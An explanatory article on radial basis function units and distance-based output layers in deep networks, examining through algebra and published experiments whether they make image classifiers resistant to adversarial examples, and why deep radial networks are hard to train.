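# Radial basis function units and distance-based output layers in deep networks: do they resist adversarial examples?

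## What are radial basis function units and distance-based output layers?

A radial basis function (RBF) unit is a neural network unit whose output depends only on the distance between its input and a stored point, the unit's centre. A distance-based output layer stores one point for each class and picks the class whose point is nearest to the layer's input. Most networks use neither, and their units instead compute a weighted sum of the input, so they respond to inputs that lie in a particular direction, however far away those inputs are.

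Both designs are relevant to machine-learning security because of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately so that a model misclassifies them. A change too small for a person to notice may cause an image classifier to mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. Researchers have proposed distance units as a structural defence since 2014, when a widely read argument attributed adversarial examples to the linearity of ordinary units. A few lines of algebra can show whether a given distance layer differs from an ordinary one.

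### Direction and distance

An input x is a list of numbers. For an image, these are the brightness values of the pixels. An ordinary unit stores a weight vector w of the same length and a number b, called the bias. It multiplies each component of x by the matching weight, adds the products, and then adds b, which gives w·x + b. The inputs that share one output value form a flat surface, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. Steps of equal length in the direction of w each raise the output by the same amount, without limit.

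The most familiar RBF unit is Gaussian. It stores a centre c and a positive number β, and computes exp(−β‖x − c‖²), where ‖x − c‖ is the straight-line distance between x and c. The output is 1 when x is at the centre and falls towards 0 as x moves away in any direction, so the inputs that share an output value form a sphere. Khanna, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, call β the inverse width, since a larger β makes the unit narrower. With β = 1, the output is 0.37 at distance 1, 0.018 at distance 2 and about 0.0001 at distance 3. With β = 0.01, it is still 0.91 at distance 3, so the unit hardly distinguishes an input at that distance from one at the centre.

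Networks of such units go back to Broomhead and Lowe's *Multivariable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks* (1988), which treats learning as fitting a surface through known data points. In the strict version, every data point gets its own basis function, centred on that point, and the output is a weighted sum of them all. This fits the noise along with the signal, so they also allowed fewer centres than data points. Once the centres and the shape of the function are fixed, only the weights remain, and linear least squares finds the best ones directly, with no risk of a poor local minimum. Broomhead and Lowe also pointed out that the hidden units divide the input space into hyperspherical regions, whereas dot-product units divide it with hyperplanes. A single hidden layer can then cover a class that occupies several disconnected regions.

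The original scheme did not require the units to be local. Lowe (2015), in *Radial Basis Function Networks*, calls the assumption that basis functions are local and Gaussian incorrect, and warns that the Gaussian can be a bad choice numerically. A basis function can also grow with distance from its centre. But the argument for using distance units as a defence against adversarial examples depends on local units, whose response fades far from the centre.

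### Choosing the nearest centre

In a deep classifier, all the layers before the last form the feature extractor f(x), which turns the raw input x into a feature vector. A standard output layer then gives each class k the score w_k·f(x) + b_k. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

A distance-based output layer stores a centre μ_k, also called a prototype, for each class and computes its squared distance from the input's feature vector f(x), d_k = ‖f(x) − μ_k‖². The network predicts the class with the smallest distance. LeNet-5, an early recogniser of handwritten digits, ended in a layer of this kind. The designer may fix the centres in advance, train them with the rest of the network, or compute them from data. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) computes them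 from data, for tasks where each new class has only a few labelled examples. It uses the mean feature vector of each class's examples as the centre, and computes class probabilities with a softmax over the negative distances, exp(−d_k) / Σ_j exp(−d_j).

*Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra, 2018) treats the distance d itself as the output of an RBF unit, so a small output means a good match. Khanna and colleagues use exp(−d) instead, which makes a large output the good match. Because exp(−d) falls as d rises, both conventions give the same predicted class when all units share one width.

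Euclidean distance weights all directions equally, but the features of real data usually vary more along some directions than others. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by giving more weight to deviations along directions in which the features vary less. Its square is (f − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_k), where the covariance matrix Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. For example, if the features have variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them, a displacement of 2 along the first axis adds 2²/4 = 1 to the squared distance, while the same displacement along the second adds 2²/1 = 4.

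Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fitted such a rule to networks already trained with softmax, without changing the networks. They averaged the feature vectors of each class to get μ_k, then pooled the deviations of all training images from their own class means to get a single Σ shared by all classes. On three standard collections of small images, choosing the nearest Mahalanobis centre in a 34-layer classifier matched the accuracy of the original softmax layer. They say this contradicts conventional belief about classifiers of this type, though the algebra makes it less surprising.

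### When a nearest-centre rule is a linear classifier

Writing f for f(x) and multiplying out the squared Euclidean distance gives

−‖f − μ_k‖² = 2μ_k·f − ‖μ_k‖² − ‖f‖².

The last term, −‖f‖², does not depend on k, so it lowers every class's score by the same amount and does not change which class scores highest. It also cancels in the softmax, because exp(−‖f‖²) is a factor of the numerator and of every term in the denominator. The remaining terms, 2μ_k·f − ‖μ_k‖², have the form w_k·f + b_k, with weights w_k = 2μ_k and bias b_k = −‖μ_k‖², as Snell and colleagues point out. The boundary between two classes is the flat surface halfway between their centres, perpendicular to the line joining them.

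The same cancellation works for the Mahalanobis distance if all classes share one Σ, because the term fᵀΣ⁻¹f is then the same for every class. Lee and colleagues give the probabilistic version. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with a shared covariance, the probability of each class given f is a softmax with weights Σ⁻¹μ_k and a bias equal to −½μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k plus the logarithm of the class's prior probability. They took this equivalence as a reason to suspect that features trained under softmax might already be roughly Gaussian within each class.

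An ordinary softmax layer can usually be rewritten as a nearest-centre layer, even though the distance rule ties each bias to the length of its weight vector. Adding one vector v to all the weight vectors of a softmax layer changes every score by the same v·f, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Choosing v so that the biases satisfy the distance rule means solving one linear equation per class, with the components of v and one common constant as unknowns. A solution exists when the network has more features than classes and its weight vectors are in general position, and the centres are then (w_k + v)/2.

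This equivalence concerns only the last layer. The rule is linear in the features but not in the input, as *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) notes, because the feature extractor f is still non-linear. Snell and colleagues suggest that their classifier works well despite the equivalence because f can supply all the non-linearity the task needs. If a trained network uses one shared metric and a softmax over distances, replacing its last layer with the equivalent linear one leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input, including adversarial ones. So if such a network resists attack better than a standard one, the cause must be how training changed f.

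### An example with two centres

Suppose two classes have centres (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in a plane of features, and β = 1. The point (10, 0) is far out on the side of the first class, and its squared distances to the centres are 9² = 81 and 11² = 121. The linear form gives the scores 2 × 10 − 1 = 19 and −2 × 10 − 1 = −21, which differ by 40, as the squared distances do. Softmax therefore assigns the second class a probability of about exp(−40), or 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the first class a probability of almost 1. But the Gaussian output for the first class is exp(−81), or about 10⁻³⁵.

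| Feature vector | Squared distances | Softmax probability of first class | Gaussian output of nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 and 4 | 0.98 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| (0, 5) | 26 and 26 | 0.5 | about 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| (10, 0) | 81 and 121 | almost exactly 1 | about 10⁻³⁵ |

Softmax depends only on the difference between the distances. It therefore gives higher confidence at (10, 0) than at the first centre, and the same output at (0, 0), which lies between the classes, as at (0, 5), which lies far from both. A rule that assigns no class when the smallest squared distance exceeds, say, 4 would accept the first centre and (0, 0) but reject (10, 0) and (0, 5).

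### What does make a difference

A distance layer differs from a linear one when the shared term does not cancel, or when the network uses the size of the distances as well as their order.

Giving each class its own metric makes the quadratic terms differ between classes, so the boundaries curve. Habib Zadeh and colleagues define a general layer with a separate matrix A_k for each class and the distance ‖A_kᵀf(x) + b_k‖ raised to a chosen power. In the squared Euclidean case, this is a Mahalanobis-type distance that weights directions differently for each class. For example, if one class has centre 0 and variance 1 on a single feature, and another has centre 3 and variance 9, the first class is nearer only between −1.5 and 0.75. The second is nearer on both sides of that interval, which no linear rule can produce with two classes.

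*Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out that when each class has its own covariance matrix Σ_k, the Mahalanobis distance alone no longer ranks the classes by likelihood. A Gaussian with a large covariance spreads its probability over a wider region, so it needs a penalty equal to the logarithm of the determinant of Σ_k. In the one-feature example, that penalty widens the first class's interval to roughly −2.3 to 1.6. Separate matrices are also harder to estimate. A class with fewer training examples than features yields a covariance matrix that has no inverse, whereas a shared matrix can be estimated from the examples of all classes.

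Unnormalised outputs keep information that softmax discards. Khanna and colleagues give each class its own Gaussian output between 0 and 1 and train each output as a separate yes-or-no classifier. The outputs need not add up to one, so they can all be close to zero for an input far from all the centres. By contrast, the usual training loss for classification is based on the assumption that each input belongs to one of the known classes.

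Rejection uses the same information to decide whether to classify an input. If the smallest d_k exceeds a threshold T, the network assigns no class. A threshold on softmax confidence works differently because, according to Habib Zadeh and colleagues, low softmax confidence reflects ambiguity between classes rather than a lack of data, as the table above shows. They concede that an input that should be rejected may still land in an accepted part of the feature space. The distance threshold checks only where f(x) lies, so an attacker who can move f(x) close enough to the wrong centre will pass it.

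The loss used to train f matters even where the final rule is linear. Cross-entropy, the standard loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the correct class. At (10, 0) with the first class correct, it is practically zero, so training barely moves the point. Habib Zadeh and colleagues instead use a loss that sums the distance to the correct centre and a penalty for every wrong centre closer than a margin λ. With λ = 10, the loss at the same point is 81, all of it from the distance to the correct centre, and training pulls the features inwards. Two networks may therefore apply the same nearest-centre rule at test time but have quite different feature extractors.

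### The vocabulary of attacks

A model's resistance to adversarial examples has to be stated for a given limit on how much the attacker may change the input. This limit, the perturbation budget ε, is measured in a stated norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one component of the input, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The two can differ greatly. On a 28 × 28-pixel digit image with brightness from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.1 can change all 784 pixels by 0.1 each, which gives an L2 norm of 2.8.

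Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how a small change in each component would affect the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, changing each component by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each, moves the result back to the nearest point inside the budget. PGD is generally the stronger test because one long step relies on the gradient staying the same throughout.

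Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the model and a black-box attacker as one with little or none, who may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. A black-box attacker can still use a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model, building adversarial examples against it and trying them on the target. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the particular defence and designs the attack against it. Defences that hold against off-the-shelf attacks have often failed against adaptive ones. NIST cites one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented thirteen defences.

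Such failures often result from gradient masking, in which the model resists gradient attacks because its gradients are uninformative, although adversarial examples exist. Gaussian units are prone to gradient masking by construction. At the point (10, 0) of the earlier example, the output of the second class is exp(−121), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Its gradient also becomes zero, so an attacker trying to raise that output has no direction to follow. The squared distance of 121 still has a usable gradient, so an adaptive attacker can reduce that distance instead.

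In adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples while the model trains and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. NIST counts it among the few approaches that have proved resilient, though it makes training longer and usually loses some accuracy on unaltered inputs. It doesn't require a particular kind of unit, so a developer can combine it with either a distance-based output layer or an ordinary one.

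## Why were locally responding units expected to resist attack?

The expectation goes back to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), who argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Earlier guesses were that the cause was the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. If linearity is the cause, using units that respond only near a stored point should remove the source of the vulnerability.

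### The argument from linearity

Suppose a unit computes w·x and an attacker adds a perturbation η to the input, which changes the output by w·η. If the attacker can change each component by at most ε, the largest shift comes from raising every component with a positive weight by ε and lowering every component with a negative weight by ε, so that η = ε sign(w). Every term in w·η is then positive, and with n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the output shifts by εmn. This shift grows with n even if ε stays the same.

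Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.25 and an assumed mean weight of 0.05, the shift is 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. In a two-class model that passes its score through a logistic function, this shift lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to about 0.005.

The L2 length of this perturbation is 0.25 × √784 = 7, the usual size in such experiments according to Goodfellow's (2016) lecture slides, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*. A random perturbation of the same length has far less effect. If every weight has magnitude 0.05 and the signs of the changes are random, the shift averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Matching the signs to the weights produces a shift 28 times that standard deviation. A change of 0.25 per pixel is visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues defend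 it because MNIST pixels essentially record ink or no ink and people can still read the altered digits.

Designers keep deep networks close to linear because that makes them easier to train. For example, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common hidden unit, outputs its weighted sum when that is positive and zero otherwise, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. FGSM likewise treats the loss of a whole network as linear near the input. For logistic regression, the FGSM step is exactly the worst perturbation within the L∞ budget. A logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits perturbed at ε = 0.25.

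### The same step against a local unit

A Gaussian unit with β = 0.1 outputs 1 for an input at its centre. The output falls to exp(−4.9), or about 0.007, at a distance of 7 from the centre, and to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ at a distance of 14. An attacker can therefore easily lower the correct class's output, but raising a wrong class's output is harder because the input has to move closer to that class's centre.

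How much harder these units make an attack depends on how far apart the classes' centres are. Suppose a unit's output is exp(−d²/10) at distance d from its centre, and an attacker can move an image a distance of 7 straight towards the wrong class's centre. If the image starts 15 away from that centre, the remaining distance is 8 and the output is 0.002. If it starts 10 away, the remaining distance is 3 and the output is 0.41. So the expectation that an attacked network will give low confidence for every class assumes that the other classes' centres are well beyond the attacker's reach, given the width of the units.

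Goodfellow and colleagues described the choice between linear and RBF units as a trade-off between recall, the share of a class's members that a unit responds to, and precision, the share of its responses that are correct. A linear unit has high recall because it responds to everything in a certain direction, but it may respond strongly to unfamiliar inputs outside the class. An RBF unit responds only near one point, so it has high precision but misses class members that lie elsewhere.

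The loss of recall is severe for raw pixels. If shifting one stroke of a digit slightly to the left switches 49 pixels between black and white, the image moves a Euclidean distance of √49 = 7, as far as the adversarial perturbation moves it. A unit narrow enough not to respond to the attacked image will not respond to this harmless variant either. Deeper RBF networks might have recovered some recall, but Goodfellow and colleagues could not train them to fit the data.

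### The MNIST experiments

What they did test was a shallow RBF network with no hidden layers. Its formula for the probability of a class is

p(y = 1 | x) = exp((x − μ)ᵀβ(x − μ)),

where μ is the centre and β is now a matrix. As printed, the formula lacks a minus sign. Unless β is negative definite, so that the quadratic term is below zero everywhere except at μ, the output does not fall off in every direction.

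They compared this network with softmax regression (a single softmax layer applied to the pixels) and a deep maxout network. One test used FGSM with ε = 0.25. The other used 10,000 noise images with each pixel drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. No answer is correct for noise, so they counted an error whenever any class received a probability above 0.5.

| Model | FGSM error | Confidence on FGSM mistakes | Noise error | Confidence on noise mistakes |
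|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 99.9% | 79.3% | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Maxout, softmax output | 89.4% | 97.6% | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout, independent sigmoid outputs | not reported | not reported | 68% | 87.9% |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% | 0% | no mistakes |

The RBF network's mean confidence was 60.6% on clean test digits, about fifty times its 1.2% on mistakes. Some of that gap is unrelated to the units. A softmax over ten classes always gives its top class at least 10%, so a mean of 1.2% was possible only because the RBF outputs did not have to add up to one. The noise test provides a rough check on the output layer's effect. Replacing maxout's softmax with independent sigmoids, each giving its own yes-or-no probability, cut the noise error from 98.35% to 68% with the same kind of hidden unit. Goodfellow and colleagues did not report the FGSM result for the sigmoid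 version, which would have been the fairer comparison.

The 0% on noise follows almost directly from the formula. The squared distance from a noise image to any fixed centre averages at least 784, the number of pixels, so noise typically lies at least 28 away, four times the length of the FGSM perturbation. At a distance of 28, a Gaussian unit with β = 0.1 outputs about exp(−78). Other networks can also handle noise well without RBF units. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on such noise and brought its error on noise to zero without losing accuracy on clean digits, but it still made mistakes on noise images after one further gradient sign step.

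A third experiment tested transfer. When an adversarial example built against one model also misleads another, both models often assign it the same wrong class. The linear account predicts this, because models trained on the same data should learn similar weights and so be vulnerable in similar directions. Goodfellow and colleagues took examples that a maxout network misclassified and gave them to the two shallow models. Softmax regression assigned maxout's wrong class to 54.6% of them, and the RBF network to 16.0%. Much of the gap arose because the RBF network misclassified fewer of the examples. Counting only the examples each shallow model got wrong, softmax regression assigned maxout's class to 84.6% and the RBF network to 54.3%.

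Dividing one pair of figures by the other gives the error rates on the examples that had misled maxout, which were about 29% for the RBF network and 65% for softmax regression. The RBF network was therefore less susceptible to examples made to fool another model. But a wrong class picked at random would match maxout's only one time in nine, so 54.3% is a high rate of agreement. The RBF network also shared softmax regression's wrong class 53.6% of the time, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the RBF network's behaviour has a strong linear component.

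### How far the claim of immunity goes

Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune to adversarial examples" in the sense that the networks have low confidence when they are wrong. The summary at the end of the paper omits that condition and lists RBF networks simply as resistant. In the experiment, the RBF network misclassified more than half of the adversarial digits. It was the most accurate of the three models, but without its error rate on clean digits, we can't tell how many of those mistakes the attack caused.

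Low confidence is useful only if the system acts on it, for example by refusing to answer below a threshold. The two averages do not show how well a threshold would work. A mean confidence of 60.6% on clean digits could mean that nearly every digit scored around 0.6, so a threshold of 5% would reject almost none of them. Or 60% of the digits could have scored 1 and the rest 0.015, so the same threshold would reject 40% of them. Goodfellow and colleagues did not give the distribution or try any threshold.

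The attack was also weak against this kind of model. FGSM takes a single long step, which suits a linear model, but an RBF unit's gradient changes in both size and direction over a distance of 7. The attack was designed to increase the loss rather than to produce confident mistakes, and an attacker can increase the loss just by moving the image away from the correct centre. A fairer test of immunity would use many small steps to raise the output of one chosen wrong class.

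By 2016 Goodfellow was more cautious. One slide in his lecture is titled "RBFs behave more intuitively", but another lists "various non-linear units" among failed defences, and a third lists nearest-neighbour classifiers as vulnerable. He said adversarially trained networks had the best empirical record of any model. Other researchers still built on the original argument. *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) cites local linearity as its reason for building networks from highly non-linear units, and Habib Zadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the bounded response of RBF units would make a deep network both robust and able to reject unfamiliar inputs.

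### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) later proved the noise result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showing that a ReLU network becomes almost certain of some class when its input is scaled up far enough. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear, apart from a constant, within each one. As an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the point αx moves outwards along a ray. Since there are finitely many regions and a ray cannot leave a convex region and come back, the ray must eventually stay in one of them. From there on, the gaps between class scores grow in proportion to α, so the softmax probability of the highest-scoring class tends to 1. This holds for almost every starting input, provided only that no two classes have identical weights in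 that final region.

For RBF networks they proved the reverse. Their network has a Gaussian unit at each training point and feeds weighted sums of the units into a softmax over K classes. Let r be the distance from the input to the nearest training point, and let A be the largest total difference between two classes' output weights. Every class probability lies within δ of 1/K whenever

r² ≥ (1/β) log(A / log(1 + Kδ)).

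Far from every unit's center, each unit outputs almost zero, so all the class scores are nearly equal. With ten classes, A = 100, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, every class is guaranteed a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 at distances beyond 8.3.

That guarantee does not cover an image at distance 7 from a training digit. A larger β would bring the boundary closer, but the units must also respond to clean test digits, which are themselves some distance from the stored ones. Small perturbations start from such clean images, where the network has to make confident predictions. The theorem therefore explains the behaviour on noise but does not rule out attacks that stay near a real image.

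Experiments by Hein and colleagues show that a network can have low confidence on noise and still have high confidence on adversarial examples. They mixed noise images into the MNIST training data of a ReLU network and trained it to give every class equal probability on the noise. Its mean confidence on new noise fell to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes, compared with 0.463 for a normally trained network. On adversarial examples made by PGD with ε = 0.3, its mean confidence was 0.987, hardly below the normal network's 0.999. A stricter version, trained on noise that had first been altered to raise the network's confidence, reduced mean confidence on adversarial examples to 0.854. On a dataset of street-number photographs, the stricter version reduced it to 0.369, so training on noise can also lower confidence on adversarial examples, but the size of the effect varies greatly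 between datasets.

Hein and colleagues note that the ReLU theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. In practice, the bounded pixel range offered little protection on MNIST. Their normally trained network reached 99.9% confidence on noise after scaling by a median factor of 1.5, and 98.7% of the scaled images still produced over 95% confidence after they were brought back into the valid range.

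The RBF guarantee does not carry over to a deep network with a distance-based output layer. The theorem is about distance between raw inputs, but such a layer uses distance between feature vectors, and f may map a distant input to a point near a centre. Hein and colleagues called obtaining a similar result for a class of neural networks a very important open problem. A softmax over plain squared distances also gives high confidence far from the centres, as in the earlier two-centre example.

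### Is linearity the cause?

Near the data, the case for local units depends on the linear explanation being right. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that this explanation ignores the size of the original score. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as n grows, the score w·x grows in proportion to n, as the shift does, so the ratio between them stays constant. They tested this by enlarging MNIST images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51, and training a linear classifier on each size. The L2 perturbation needed for the classifier to mislabel 99% of the digits was 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. This is about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

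They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has a noisy left half, and its right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier gives no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel in the right half. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half from black towards white, which would change a person's answer too.

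In the boundary-tilting account, adversarial examples arise when the class boundary tilts so that it lies close to the data. For linear classifiers, the tilt is the angle from the nearest-centroid rule, which compares an image with the mean image of each class. Strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, moved the classifier towards that rule and minimised the problem. This complicates the original argument because the nearest-centroid rule is both linear and distance-based, and its advantage comes from the position of its boundary, not from local response.

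Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, correct the growth rate but keep the rest of the argument. Standard initialisation makes a unit's weights smaller as its number of inputs grows, in proportion to 1/√n, to keep the scale of its output constant. The shift therefore grows in proportion to √n. Going from 784 to 40,000 inputs would multiply it by 7, rather than by 51 as in the original argument. They proved this growth for a wide class of ReLU networks at initialisation and found that it persisted through training, though strong regularisation weakened and eventually removed it. Tanay and Griffin's constant ratio is compatible with this result because the enlarged images in their experiment contain the same digits and the trained weights align with them, so the score grows along with the shift.

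In their experiments, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that vulnerability was closely related to the average size of the loss gradient. A local unit should then help to the extent that it makes gradients smaller near real inputs, which is a narrower claim than saying that non-linearity helps. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) confirms across many image datasets and architectures that high input dimension is a basic factor in vulnerability, but leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

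### Later tests of shallow radial classifiers

The classifiers most similar to the 2014 network are kernel classifiers, which place basis functions at training points and take a weighted sum of their outputs. A common type, the support vector machine (SVM), keeps only the training points that determine the boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) tested Gaussian SVMs on a two-class MNIST task. Changing the width setting from 1 to 0.1 raised the measured robustness from 0.16 to 0.32 and lowered test error from 1.1% to 0.5%. However, the task was easy, and according to the paper, such a classifier often assigns one class small pockets of the input space and gives the other class everything else. An attacker who starts in a pocket only has to leave it, because with two classes a lack of response can count as a confident answer for the other class.

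Width also affects whether the attack works properly. In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) found that less smooth Gaussian kernels sharply reduced the success of gradient-descent attacks without reducing accuracy. They treated this as a weakness of the attack as well as a defence, and proposed another way to construct adversarial inputs. Narrow units are especially prone to gradient masking, so a failed gradient attack on them is weak evidence of robustness.

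*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger test, using PGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, and a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. Kernel classifiers generally lost accuracy more slowly than normally trained networks as the perturbation budget grew. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, a Gaussian kernel classifier trained with logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 40/255 (about 0.16), while an adversarially trained convolutional network kept 28.0%. The black-box attack showed no gradient masking in these classifiers, but it did show masking in a related model that approximates a different kernel with random features.

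Local response alone cannot explain the logistic version's 73.4%. With the same Gaussian kernel and attack budget, a squared-error loss gave 12.5% and an SVM gave 16.2%, both below the adversarially trained network. The logistic version also had lower clean accuracy than almost every other model. All the attacks maximised the cross-entropy loss, and none worked directly on the distances to the training points.

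The advantage shrank on harder images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, kernel classifiers beat fully connected networks by at most 4 percentage points in four of five two-class comparisons. Yadav and colleagues also tested kernels that learn how to weight input directions, much as a Mahalanobis distance does. These often classified clean images better but became less robust with more rounds of learning.

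## Why are deep networks of radial units hard to train?

A single layer of RBF units misses too many members of each class, so Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper models built from quadratic units, including deep RBF networks. In these units, a squared term lowers the response as the input moves away from a centre, an effect they called quadratic inhibition. Every model with enough quadratic inhibition to resist perturbation had high training error when trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD, the standard training method, repeatedly moves all the parameters a small step down the gradient of the loss on a few examples.

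Goodfellow and colleagues gave no figures, but a high training error means that the models failed even on the examples used to train them. The models are unlikely to have lacked capacity, because an RBF network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units. The problem is more likely to have been optimisation, and they concluded that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb".

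Even sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, need careful tuning to stay mostly in their near-linear middle range. Models that are easy to train tend to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, but there are exceptions. Maxout networks are easy to optimise, yet in the same paper, adversarial training cut the FGSM error of one such network from 89.4% to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues hoped for better optimisation methods that could train more non-linear models.

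### Flat regions, empty space and starting values

A Gaussian unit's output has a slope of −2βr exp(−βr²) at distance r from its centre. With β = 0.1, the size of the slope peaks at 0.27, at a distance of 2.2. It is 0.01 at a distance of 7, and doubling that distance reduces it to about 9 × 10⁻⁹, which makes the training signal about a million times weaker. By contrast, a ReLU unit has the same slope for every input on its active side.

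Depth makes this worse because backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient, works backwards from the loss and multiplies the slopes of successive layers. If four layers each contribute a factor of 0.01, the gradient has shrunk by a factor of 10⁻⁸ when it reaches the first layer. A unit whose centre starts far from all the data gets almost no correction, so its centre barely moves.

In high dimensions, it is difficult to choose a width that avoids the flat regions. If two images each have 784 pixels with random values between 0 and 1, the squared distance between them averages about 131, with a standard deviation of only 5.5. A unit with β = 1 centred on one of the images outputs about 10⁻⁵⁷ for the other, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. With β = 0.01, the output is close to 0.27 for nearly every random image, so the unit hardly distinguishes them. Distances between real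 images vary more, but the designer still has to match the width to the typical distance, which differs between layers and changes as training alters the features.

Each local unit also covers very little of a high-dimensional space. A grid with three centres along each axis needs 59,049 units for ten inputs and about 10³⁷⁴ for a 784-pixel image. The centres therefore have to start near the data, and most classical training methods were ways of placing them there. *Learning in Deep Radial Basis Function Networks* (Wurzberger and Schwenker, 2024) traces the development of these methods. Broomhead and Lowe sampled centres from the training data or the input space. Moody and Darken used k-means clustering, which divides the data into k groups, and placed a centre at the mean of each group. They set each width from the distances to neighbouring centres, so that adjacent units overlapped. Later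 researchers added a third phase, in which backpropagation adjusts centres, widths and output weights together.

These methods suit a single hidden layer, where the data to be clustered stay fixed. There was also little theoretical reason to add layers, because one layer can already approximate any continuous function. According to Wurzberger and Schwenker, researchers mostly kept the single-layer design and worked on better starting values and basis functions.

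### A unit that measures only the largest difference

Luca de Alfaro describes *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* as essentially a long answer to the conjectures of Goodfellow and colleagues. His unit, called RBFI, is a Gaussian that measures distance with the L∞ norm (the "I" stands for infinity). Its output is

exp(−max_i (u_i(x_i − w_i))²),

where w is the centre and each u_i ≥ 0 is a scaling factor that sets how much input i counts. The unit squares the scaled difference for every input and keeps only the largest. For example, with centre (0, 1), scaling factors (3, 1) and input (0.2, 0.9), the two squares are 0.36 and 0.01. The output is exp(−0.36), or 0.70.

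An RBFI unit keeps only the largest difference in response to the linearity argument, in which many small changes add up to a large shift. The changes do not add up in an RBFI unit because only one input determines its output at any point. If the scaling factors stay the same size, the steepest slope of a Euclidean RBF unit, measured against an L∞ change, grows with the square root of the number of inputs, while that of an RBFI unit does not grow.

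De Alfaro compares this unit to an And gate because its output is near 1 only if every input with a large scaling factor is near its stored value. He also defines an Or unit, whose output is one minus the And output, which is 0.30 in the example. The Or output is near 1 if any input with a large scaling factor is far from its stored value. A layer may consist of And units, Or units or a random mixture fixed during training. The choice made little difference in his largest networks, whose mean accuracies ranged from 96.79% to 96.96%.

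### Pseudogradients

RBFI units have the usual flat regions, and the maximum also makes them hard to train because its true derivative is 1 for the largest term and 0 for all the others. In a unit with 784 inputs, each training example therefore updates only one of the 784 components of the centre and one of the 784 scaling factors.

De Alfaro deals with both problems by changing only backpropagation. The network computes its outputs with the true functions, but the backward pass uses substitutes for two of the derivatives, which gives what he calls a pseudogradient. If z is the largest squared difference, the unit's output is e^(−z), with derivative −e^(−z). The backward pass replaces this derivative with −1/√(1+z). Both equal −1 at the centre, but at z = 25 the true derivative has size 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ and the substitute has size 0.196.

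The substitute is the exact derivative of −2√(1+z). Far from the centre, this function keeps falling almost in proportion to the distance, whereas the unit's actual output levels off at zero. The correction to a distant centre therefore hardly weakens with distance.

In his main experiments, the two slopes differed less than they do at z = 25. He limited the scaling factors to between 0.01 and 3, and the centres to between 0 and 1, the range of the pixels, so z could not exceed 9. At z = 9, the slopes are 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 0.32, which still differ by a factor of about 2,600.

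Where the network takes the maximum y of several terms z_i, the backward pass multiplies the feedback to each term by e^(z_i − y). The largest term gets the full amount, a term smaller by 1 gets 0.37 of it, and a term smaller by 5 gets 0.007. Inputs whose terms were close to the maximum therefore also receive a correction. Neither formula needed fine tuning, since de Alfaro could train the networks with a range of similar functions.

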